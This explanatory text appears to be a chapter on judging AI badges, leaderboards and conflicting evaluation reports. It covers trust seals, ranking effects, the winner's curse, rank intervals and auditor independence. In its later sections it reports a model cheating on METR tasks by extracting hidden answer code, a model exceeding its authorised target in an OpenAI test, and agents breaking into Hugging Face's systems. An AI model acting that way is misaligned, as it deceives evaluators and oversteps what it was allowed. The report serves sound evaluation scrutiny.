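A large buyer can also change who applies for the badge. If a city announces well in advance that bidders must hold it, acceptable vendors who want the contract have to apply too, and the badge's value moves back towards 77%. If the city announces the requirement too late for them to apply, it shuts out 33 of the 60 acceptable assistants in the second row.

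### A case from online trust seals

Comparable figures for AI badges are lacking, but Edelman tested for this kind of selection among the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s, of which TRUSTe was the best-known issuer. To judge the sites independently, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

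In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular sites. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The seal was therefore a bad sign, though a weak one, since most sites that held it passed. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. He found some positive value in BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements.

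TRUSTe did little to remove bad members. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. TRUSTe also concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It replied that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that it had mistakenly included one of Edelman's examples in its own list of certified sites. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepts that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal.

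The difference in scope is a fair defence of how TRUSTe applied its own rules. It is less helpful to shoppers, who probably took the seal as a general sign that a site was honest. SiteAdvisor's tests came closer to measuring that.

The 12% failure rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because TRUSTe could have screened out most of the bad applicants and still have certified a worse group than the sites that never applied. Suppose that all 12 failures in every 100 applicants were untrustworthy sites. Of the 88 that received the seal, 5.4%, or about five, were also untrustworthy. That would make about 17 of the 100 applicants untrustworthy, nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal.

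In theory, a seal like this should not last, because users would learn to ignore it and firms would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it can survive if some users learn slowly or never learn. A seal might start with reputable members, and worse firms could then profit from the reputation those members had built. The same could happen with an AI badge, since most buyers get little feedback on their choices.

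### What to ask about a badge

People often assume a badge covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which a seal for a website's business practices and security raised shoppers' expectations of the products on sale. Seven questions help people find out what a badge covers, and TRUSTe's history shows why most of them matter.

| Ask about | What to find out | Why it matters |
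|---|---|---|
| Standard | What must a holder do beyond obeying the law? | TRUSTe's first listed rule, an unsubscribe function for emails, repeated a duty under US law |
| Version | Which release and settings did the issuer test? | An update can change how an AI system behaves |
| Scope | Does the badge cover the company, the model or the whole product? | TRUSTe's website seal did not cover problems with the software that a site offered |
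| Issuer | Who did the testing, and does the issuer confirm the badge? | TRUSTe's customer list included a site that it had never certified |
| Payer | Does the issuer earn more by passing more applicants? | The sites that TRUSTe certified also paid it |
| Expiry | When was the last check, and has the issuer ever withdrawn a badge? | A badge that issuers almost never withdraw may outlast the good practice behind it |
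| Failure rate | How many applicants fail, and can they try again? | A test that nearly everyone passes in the end tells a buyer little |

Repeat attempts can weaken even a good test. In the example where everybody applies, suppose each vendor that fails tries once more with the same assistant and the same chances of passing. The share of unacceptable assistants with a badge rises from 40% to 64%, while the share of acceptable ones rises only from 90% to 99%. The probability that a badged assistant is acceptable then falls from 77% to 70%. If vendors fix real faults between attempts, a second try is harmless or even useful, so the office should also ask what they changed.

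## Rank order and side-by-side comparison

Someone who chooses from a ranked table sees an order as well as the scores, and the order can influence the choice more than the scores justify.

### Whether rank itself changes choices

High ranks usually go to good institutions, which would attract people anyway, so it is hard to tell how many more people come because of the rank. Researchers have addressed this problem using the hospital and college rankings in *US News & World Report*, an American magazine.

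For each leading hospital in a specialty, such as cancer or heart care, the magazine prints both a rank and a quality score. Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, used both to separate the effect of a hospital's rank from the effect of the quality information behind it. If patients respond only to quality, a hospital should lose the same number of patients for a given fall in its score, whether or not it drops behind a rival. In 1998, the University of California's San Francisco hospital fell from sixth to eighth for digestive disorders, behind its Los Angeles counterpart. Between 2002 and 2003, the gap between the two hospitals' scores changed by the same amount, but neither hospital's rank changed. Pope tested whether rank changes like the one in 1998 had an effect beyond that of the change in score.

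The data, from 1994 to 2004, covered patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Pope compared each specialty at each hospital with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between hospitals.

| What Pope tested | Change in patients for each place gained |
|---|---|
| Non-emergency patients | +0.88% |
| Non-emergency patients, with the published quality score held constant | +1.01% |
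| Emergency patients | −0.34% (not significant) |
| Non-emergency patients, effect of the next ranking before it came out | +0.35% (not significant) |

The effect of rank did not shrink when Pope held the quality score constant, so patients were not simply reacting to the score. If a growing local population had brought in the extra patients, admissions should also have risen among emergency patients, who rarely get to choose a hospital, but those admissions did not. The test with the next ranking is weaker evidence, because the margins of error are too wide to show that its effect was smaller.

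Each year, hospitals moved an average of 5.5 places in the rankings, and these changes shifted about 5% of a typical specialty's non-emergency patients. Pope can't tell whether the patients read the magazine themselves or were referred by doctors who had read it.

These people were responding to rankings that mostly reflected hospitals' reputations among doctors. *US News* said that reputation made up a third of a hospital's score, with death rates and other measures making up the rest. But reputation varied much more between hospitals than death rates did, and in the 2000 edition it explained about 95% of the differences in the final scores, while death rates alone explained less than 1%.

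Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found a similar effect for colleges. When *US News* printed explicit ranks, a college that rose by one place received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, their ranks had no effect. Readers still had the quality data and the method for calculating the ranks, but it seems that few worked them out.

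The exact size of the effect on colleges is uncertain. The abstract of an earlier paper by Luca and Smith, reproduced in the blog post *College rankings* (2010), gives a range of 0.3% to 0.9% for each place. Ranks can also change when the colleges stay the same. The California Institute of Technology rose from ninth to first in a year purely because the magazine changed its method, according to Luca and Smith, as quoted in a student essay by Friedman in *Rethinking National University Rankings*.

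Some places in a ranking matter more than others. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, in *Perceptions of institutional quality*, estimate that applications drop by 2% to 6% when a college falls out of the top 50, with no matching drop in quality. The first page of the printed guide ended at number 50.

### What carries over to AI systems

Rankings probably influence people who choose AI systems too. Patients and students had more at stake than most software buyers, and they still responded to rank. Amsterdam's officials expected to be drawn towards the top model if they saw raw scores, and a ranking makes the top model even easier to find.

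The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI. *US News* publishes one famous list a year, while AI has many leaderboards that rank models differently and change often. Five of the eight researchers in *The Trust Paradox* barely knew of any. Medicare pays hospitals fixed prices, so its patients paid no more for a higher-ranked hospital, but the top AI model may cost far more than the tenth. On the other hand, developers may find it easier to act on a ranking, because they can often switch models in an afternoon, while many patients can't travel to a distant hospital.

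Students may also follow rankings for a reason that doesn't apply to most AI buyers. Luca and Smith's earlier paper suggests that rankings help students coordinate, since good students want to go where other good students go. A developer gets some of the same benefit from a popular model, because other people will have written tools for it, but a housing office gets very little.

A 1% effect across thousands of patients is also a poor guide to a single purchase. Most patients would have gone to the same hospital anyway. An office that looks only at the top five systems won't consider one that falls from fifth to sixth, but it may not care whether a system is first or second.

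### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

Rankings and side-by-side tables of scores both let people compare systems, and comparison changes which features people notice. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this with two second-hand music dictionaries. Some people saw only one and said how much they would pay for it, while others saw both together.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
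|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average offer when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average offer when seen together | $19 | $27 |

Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The number of entries therefore had little influence until people could compare it with another dictionary's. Hsee used the term "evaluability" for how easily someone can judge a feature without a comparison. A feature with low evaluability gains weight when people see the options together.

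Safety rates are very hard to judge on their own. Suppose that assistant B gives a smooth demonstration and its vendor reports that 1.45% of its replies broke the safety standard. An official who sees only B can judge the demonstration but can't tell whether 1.45% is good. If the official also sees that assistant A's rate is 0.55%, B's rate counts against it. City employees who score each bid separately before meeting to compare them may therefore give safety rates less weight than they would if they saw all the bids together.

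The problem with side-by-side comparison is that readers judge each system against the others in the table. B looks poor beside A but fine beside C, which has a rate of 1.55%. A vendor can therefore make almost any rate look respectable by choosing which competitors to include in its own table.

People may also give weight to differences that are too small to matter. If two assistants score 92.1 and 92.4 on refusals, an official who sees both scores may pay more for the second, even though nobody using the assistants could notice the difference.

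The French government runs a public website where people compare AI models, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals which models they were. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes. Termignon and colleagues write that comparing models in pairs makes differences in language, style and culture more noticeable than using one model at a time. Hsee's result makes this plausible, but they did not test it.

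Comparing answers side by side is a poor way to notice rare failures. Even if every question were as risky as a safety test prompt, only about 2% of comparisons between A and B would include a violation. Someone who compared them on 30 such questions would still have a 55% chance of seeing no violation from either. A table of measured rates is better for comparing rare failures, though live answers are more useful for judging tone or clarity.

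### Why the winner's score tends to fall

Suppose ten systems all handle exactly 90% of prompts properly, and a testing body gives each of them 200 prompts. Chance alone will spread their scores out. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

*√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points*

On a bell curve, the best of ten is again 1.54 standard errors above the average, so the top system will typically score about 93.3% and the bottom one about 86.7%. The ranking is meaningless, even though a table of these scores seems to show a clear leader and loser.

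The winner's expected score on a fresh set of 200 prompts is 90%, because it was never better than the other systems. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each score is a fair estimate by itself, but picking the highest one favours systems that were lucky.

Real systems differ, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true rates also follow a bell curve, then

*Share of the lead that is real = variance of the true rates ÷ (variance of the true rates + variance from chance)*

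The next table applies this to ten systems whose true rates average 90%, with 200 prompts each.

| Standard deviation of the true rates | Winner's average score | Its expected score on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (all identical) | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| 2.1 points | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| 4.2 points | 97.3% | 95.8% |

In the last two rows, the winner is still the best guess, so choosing it is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to expect it to repeat its score. This matters most when the office has set a floor. If ten systems all have a true score of 90% and the floor is 92%, at least one will clear the floor by chance about 90% of the time.

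A longer list makes the problem worse. With 100 identical systems instead of ten, the winner would score about 95%. Longer tests help, but halving the winner's lucky lead takes four times as many prompts. The calculation assumes that each system's failures are independent. In practice, systems often answer the same prompts, and several tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the differences between them are somewhat less random.

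Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 AI benchmarks. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, found the winner on one half, and checked its score on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.4 points. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the error on full benchmarks should be nearer 1.7 points.

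They then estimated a correction for each full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults, two systems shared first place with 79.2% in early 2026. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction, so several of the systems announced as new leaders may just have been lucky.

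### How researchers build rank intervals

A corrected score doesn't tell the chooser how secure a system's place is. For that, Xu and colleagues calculate a rank interval by simulating many slightly different versions of the test:

1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each draw has 268.
2. Score every model on the tasks drawn, and rank the models.
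3. Repeat this 5,000 times and record how often each model lands in each place.
4. Cut off the top 10% and the bottom 10% of each model's places. The range that remains is its rank interval.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap. The usual version draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, but it can be unreliable when models are nearly tied, which is when people choosing between them need it. Drawing fewer tasks reduces this problem.

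On SWE-bench Verified, each of the two leading models ranked first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place model ranked first in 26%. The leaders' rank intervals run from first to sixth, and the third-place model's runs from first to seventh. The two models tied for ninth could rank anywhere from fifth to 21st.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use a different method that needs no resampling. They compare every pair of models with a statistical test and count the clear results:

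*Best possible place = 1 + number of models that are significantly better*

*Worst possible place = number of models − number that are significantly worse*

For the housing office's assistants, this method again ranks A first and gives B and C the same interval, second to third. The 12 violations between B and C are fewer than the roughly 19 that chance would typically produce.

With many models, some pairs will look different by chance, so the tests have to be stricter. Among the ten identical systems, the gap between top and bottom averages 6.5 points, which would be significant on an ordinary test. After a correction for comparing each system with nine others, the gap would have to be about 8.3 points to be significant, and the rank interval for all ten systems would usually still run from first to tenth.

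In simulations with tied models, Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for a bootstrap method. They did not test the bootstrap version that Xu and colleagues use, which draws fewer tasks to handle ties. Their standard was also demanding, because an interval had to include every rank a tied model could hold. Still, the result is a reason to treat bootstrap intervals as the narrowest plausible range when models have similar scores.

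Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate the range of places a model is likely to take on a new task. A model that comes tenth on every task has the same average place as one that alternates between first and 19th. The steady model suits someone who needs predictable results, while the other is worth trying for anyone whose work resembles the tasks where it ranks first. The range applies only if the new task comes from the same family as the old ones, and dealing with angry tenants is probably unlike the tasks on a general leaderboard.

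Both methods deal only with chance. Even when the interval is narrow, the developer may have trained its model on the test questions or submitted only its best attempt, and the test may not be relevant to the work someone needs the system for.

### Tiers and their boundaries

Few people want to read an interval for every model, so Xu and colleagues also sort models into tiers. They start with the leader and go down the list, adding each model whose interval shares at least one place with the interval of every model already in the tier. When a model fails this test, it starts the next tier.

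| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Winner's score | Corrected score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

On Tau2 Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks, five of the seven models share the leading tier. Someone choosing from the published ranking would see one of those five in first place and another in fifth, but 50 tasks are too few to establish that order. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the leading tier.

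Tests with few tasks tend to put many models in the same tier, but the number of tasks isn't the only cause. Tau2 Telecom has one model in its top tier with 114 tasks, while SWE-bench Verified has 13 with 500 tasks because its top models' scores are closer together.

A tier gives buyers a sensible shortlist. If five systems appear equally safe, a buyer can choose among them on privacy or price without feeling that they have given up the safest one. But a shared tier does not prove that the systems are equally safe. A test with only 20 prompts might put every system in the top tier, including a dangerous one, and each vendor could then advertise a top-tier result. Readers need to know how large the test was to interpret a tier.

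Tier boundaries, like grade boundaries, are also partly arbitrary. Xu and colleagues form each model's interval by cutting off 20% of its simulated ranks. When they cut off less, the intervals widen and more models join the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified.

| Share of simulated places kept | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 95% | 24 |
| 99% | 29 |

Whether a model in 20th place is in the leading tier therefore depends on a setting that few readers will see. Even with the setting fixed, models on either side of a boundary can be more alike than models in the same tier. The models tied for ninth place are in the leading tier with the two leaders, but their intervals overlap with the leaders' intervals only at fifth and sixth place, and overlap far more with those of models just below the boundary.

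This objection supports publishing the intervals along with the tiers, but it does little to justify going back to ranks. A ranking puts a boundary between every pair of neighbours, even those the test can't separate. Tiers have far fewer boundaries, and their width at least depends on how much evidence there is. They could still distort choices if people treat the end of the first tier as applicants treated the end of the first page in *US News*, because a system that narrowly missed the first tier would lose more attention than it should.

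### Users who disagree behind one ranking

More data would narrow the intervals but would not help if users want different things. Leaderboards based on votes, such as LMArena, usually give each model one quality score. They assume that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, no matter who is voting. This is called the Bradley–Terry model, and the French government's site uses it too.

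*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a leaderboard can hide disagreement among users. In one example population, 60% of users rank six models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Whichever two models the site compares, the one earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes, so the leaderboard lists all six from *a* to *f*.

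A second population has ten equal groups with a mixture of preferences. Its votes on every pair match the divided population's, so it gets the same leaderboard. But everyone in it likes *a*, *b* or *c* best, so anyone who tries only the top three will find their favourite. In the divided population, 40% of users who do the same will see only the three models they like least, and their favourite is at the bottom of the table.

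If a site's operators look only at the vote totals for each pair of systems, they cannot work out which population of voters produced the leaderboard, however many votes they collect. They would also need to know which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule for fairer lists. For a list of *k* models, no more than 1/*k* of users should prefer any one omitted model to every model listed. For a list of three, the limit is a third. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer *f* to each of *a*, *b* and *c*, so the list breaks the rule, and *f* should replace one of them.

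They also tested the rule on simulated users whose preferences were based on how LMArena's top 20 models ranked for different kinds of request. The standard ranking broke the rule only for lists of four or five models, and only when users with the same kind of request had fairly similar tastes. Their own methods never broke it. This suggests that the problem can occur with realistic preferences, but not that LMArena's current top models serve most users badly. The new methods need each person to vote on several pairs chosen during voting, so a site can't simply apply them to the votes it already has.

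A ranking for a specific kind of use is more helpful to people with unusual needs than an overall ranking. For example, a housing office may want a cautious assistant that refers tenants to a human, while most voters on a public ranking site prefer one that answers everything. The best assistant for the office might then be well down the site's list.

Some safety properties do not depend on what users prefer, so counting votes more fairly does not help assess them. An assistant that reveals one tenant's address to another has failed, however many users like its answers. Voters see the replies to their own questions and would rarely encounter such a leak, so the office needs a measured privacy result as well as a ranking of what people prefer.

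## Judging evaluation reports that disagree

Suppose the housing office finds two privacy results for the same assistant, 93% in the vendor's system card and 71% in a university laboratory's report. If the office requires at least 75%, the assistant passes on the vendor's result and fails on the laboratory's. Averaging the two to get 82% doesn't help if the laboratory tested last year's release.

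Five checks can help the office decide which report to rely on. They work best in the order below, because a test of the wrong product is of little use even if the testers were careful and independent.

| Check | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test cover the version on offer, with the same safeguards and tools? | Testers used the current release as customers get it | Testers used an older release, or the bare model without its filters |
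| Who ran the test, and who paid? | The vendor could neither pick the tester nor block the findings | The vendor picked the tester, paid the fee and approved the text |
| Could another party repeat it? | Settings, prompts and scoring rules are public, or an outside body has checked them | A score with no account of the set-up |
| Does the report give the uncertainty and the failed runs? | A margin of error, the number of runs, and the treatment of odd ones | One figure, possibly the best of several |
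| Does the conclusion follow from the result? | Testers stated beforehand what result would change their minds | A broad claim of safety from one narrow test |

### One model in two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an AI model has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. On one day in September 2026, the foundation that runs the test published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

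ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
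| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The set-up mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard set-up with maximum effort.

Both scores are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The Standard set-up compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, so it suits a developer who is still choosing between them. A developer who has settled on OpenAI and will use those features learns more from the adapter result.

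Comparing scores from the two set-ups can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the news site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but by 55 points instead of 92.

Developers' own documents can also mix results from different test set-ups. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticises a table of several models' scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Only the scores for two older Claude models are comparable with each other, because the others came from different methods.

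Safeguards can make as much difference as tools. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model will exceed its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Sol ran without its production safeguards, so its customers should not expect the 48% rate. A reader would also need to know whether Astra ran without safeguards before crediting the whole improvement to the model.

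A test without safeguards can still be appropriate, because it shows what an attacker could get from the model after defeating the filters. But the housing office mainly needs to know how the assistant behaves with its filters on, so it should give more weight to a report that tested it that way.

### What happens when the tested firm pays

The best experimental evidence on paid testers comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit yearly audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

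1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just inside it. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Plants responded to the more accurate audits by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

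Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Gujarat's rules already required recertification every two years and set a three-year limit on auditing the same plant. But audits often sold for less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors had invented some of the readings.

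More frequent inspections had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the study's funders, describes a second experiment by the same team that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An AI testing institute with a scientific reputation probably has more to lose from a false report than a Gujarati auditor selling cheap audit reports, but someone choosing a system can still ask who picked the tester, whether the fee depended on the result, and whether anyone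 rechecked a sample of the results. Many results just above the pass mark are also a reason for suspicion.

### How independent outside AI tests are

An honest outside tester may still work under the developer's terms. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR believed they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

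The terms for outside researchers were tighter after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

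*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as an outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices and a verification of its safety claims, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. A laboratory that sends prompts to a chatbot through the public interface can run a useful test, but not an audit in this sense.

### The case for self-testing

Developers know their own systems better than outsiders do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from July, before Astra's release. In one of the games, no leading model on the public table had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI used its own set-up, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. Testers who don't know about such settings can underestimate a model, which is a more serious mistake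 than overestimating it when the ability is dangerous.

Developers can also respond quickly. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, and by September OpenAI had built a test based on it and run it on Astra. Developers can examine a model's internal calculations without showing them to outsiders. Goyal and colleagues explain that companies resist giving outsiders access to these calculations because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Even an ordinary connection to a model can let outsiders copy its abilities or extract training data.

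Despite these advantages, a company still has a conflict of interest. It has a commercial reason to look for settings that raise an ability score and less reason to look for settings that reveal a danger. Readers can't easily tell how hard it looked for dangers.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much outsiders lose by not seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, their access to the audited model's internals, and the number of queries they could make.

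| Audit task | Audited models | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect when a developer has swapped a model's real response for its response to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger auditing network |

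Extra queries can therefore sometimes make up for limited access. A privacy leak shows up in an assistant's replies, so a laboratory with enough prompts could probably measure it well from outside. It would have more trouble detecting that the vendor had supplied false replies for the test. The audits were simulated, and the fairness task used tiny models with five inputs, so the results are a rough guide to real chatbots.

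### Whether anybody could repeat the test

Many published scores come with too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a website that collects reported results, flags such gaps with four signals. The paper *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) explains how the site determines them.

| Signal | Question for the reader | How the site judges it | Main limit |
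|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could somebody else rerun the test? | Looks for basic settings, such as the randomness of replies and their maximum length | Leaves out other details that can change a result, such as hardware |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | Counts how many of 28 fields have an entry | Does not judge how good the entries are |
| Provenance and risk | Who reported the result, and which risks does the test relate to? | Labels the source as the developer or an outside party, and adds risk categories | Relies on what reporters state about their links to the developer |
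| Comparability | Can the reader compare this score with another? | Flags different set-ups and gaps of more than 5 points | Ignores chance variation |

The completeness signal in Evaluation Cards is easy to misread. Reuel and colleagues calculate it from the documentation for each benchmark, so a well-documented mathematics test can score highly for a model that nobody has tested for safety. The paper's guide for policymakers presents the signal as showing whether anybody tested the relevant risk areas, though it also directs readers to a separate section of each model's page that lists the areas covered.

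By the paper's count, only 1,763 of the 50,461 results in the collection (3.5%) have complete set-up documentation. Even that figure is generous, because most tests require only two settings to be documented. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, the site's requirements also include the testers' plan and the limits they set, and no result has either.

Developers documented their own results worst. In the 180 cases where both a developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. The median benchmark has only three of the 28 desired documentation fields (10.7%).

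Readers can rarely check a score against a second source, because only one party has reported a score for each of 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 points in 94 of 181 cases. Chance explains some of these gaps. If an assistant's true score is 90%, the scores from two fair tests of 200 prompts each will differ by more than 5 points just under 10% of the time. With 50 prompts each, they will differ by that much about 40% of the time.

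A score may be correct even if the report leaves out a setting, but the office then can't find out why one report gives 93% and the other 71%. If both evaluations covered the right product, that is a good reason to prefer the better-documented report.

### What system cards leave out

STREAM, a reporting standard for AI companies' system cards, is more demanding than the basic settings on the Evaluation Cards site. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. So far it covers only question sets on chemical and biological dangers, but most of its 28 criteria would make sense for other safety tests.

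STREAM's criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how the test was built and scored, how testers ran the model, the results, a comparison such as human performance, and how the results are interpreted. For instance, a model card should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the number of runs. If a detail would help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM measures only how well a company reports a test, so a company could get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly.

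In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped write, to three system cards from spring 2025. They chose cards with unusually full documentation and invited the companies to challenge their judgments.

| System card | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
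| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 that applied |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 that applied |

Between them, the cards at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of the cards included an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a description of what findings would have overturned the company's conclusion.

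The companies published these cards before STREAM existed, and apparently no one has published an audit of 2026 system cards against it, so the scores don't show how well the three companies report now. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar checklist for reports of any kind of evaluation, covering the background, the design choices and the reasons for them.

### Failed runs and uncertain scores

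METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results from one set of runs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol often cheated. In one software task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

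| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

Counting the attempts where Sol cheated as failures could understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

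The first figure is the most useful for deciding what work to give Sol, since a faked solution is useless to the person who needs the work done. For people worried about safety, the cheating itself is more informative. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers wouldn't have known about the cheating or that the number was in doubt.

Safety scores are just as sensitive to method as measures of ability such as METR's time horizon and ARC-AGI-3. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes EuroSafeAI's scoreboard, which tests 18 models with 1,188 harmful requests and other safety questions. The testers reword each item in several ways and place it in an invented work scenario. Users can see either the average score over all versions or a score based on the worst reply to each item. Switching from the average to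 the worst reply lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

Part of that drop is unavoidable. Suppose an assistant handles 90% of requests properly and testers word each request in five ways. If its failures are random, it will handle all five versions of only 59% of requests (0.9⁵). If it always fails on the same requests, the worst-case score will still be 90%. The average is the better guide to ordinary use, but the worst case matters more if attackers can keep rewording a request until it works.

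Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a score, just as picking the top of a ranking does. If the true score is 90% and each run uses 200 prompts, the best of five runs will average about 92.5%. The number of runs also matters for OpenAI's 0% for Astra, because if that result came from only 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

### Whether the conclusion follows

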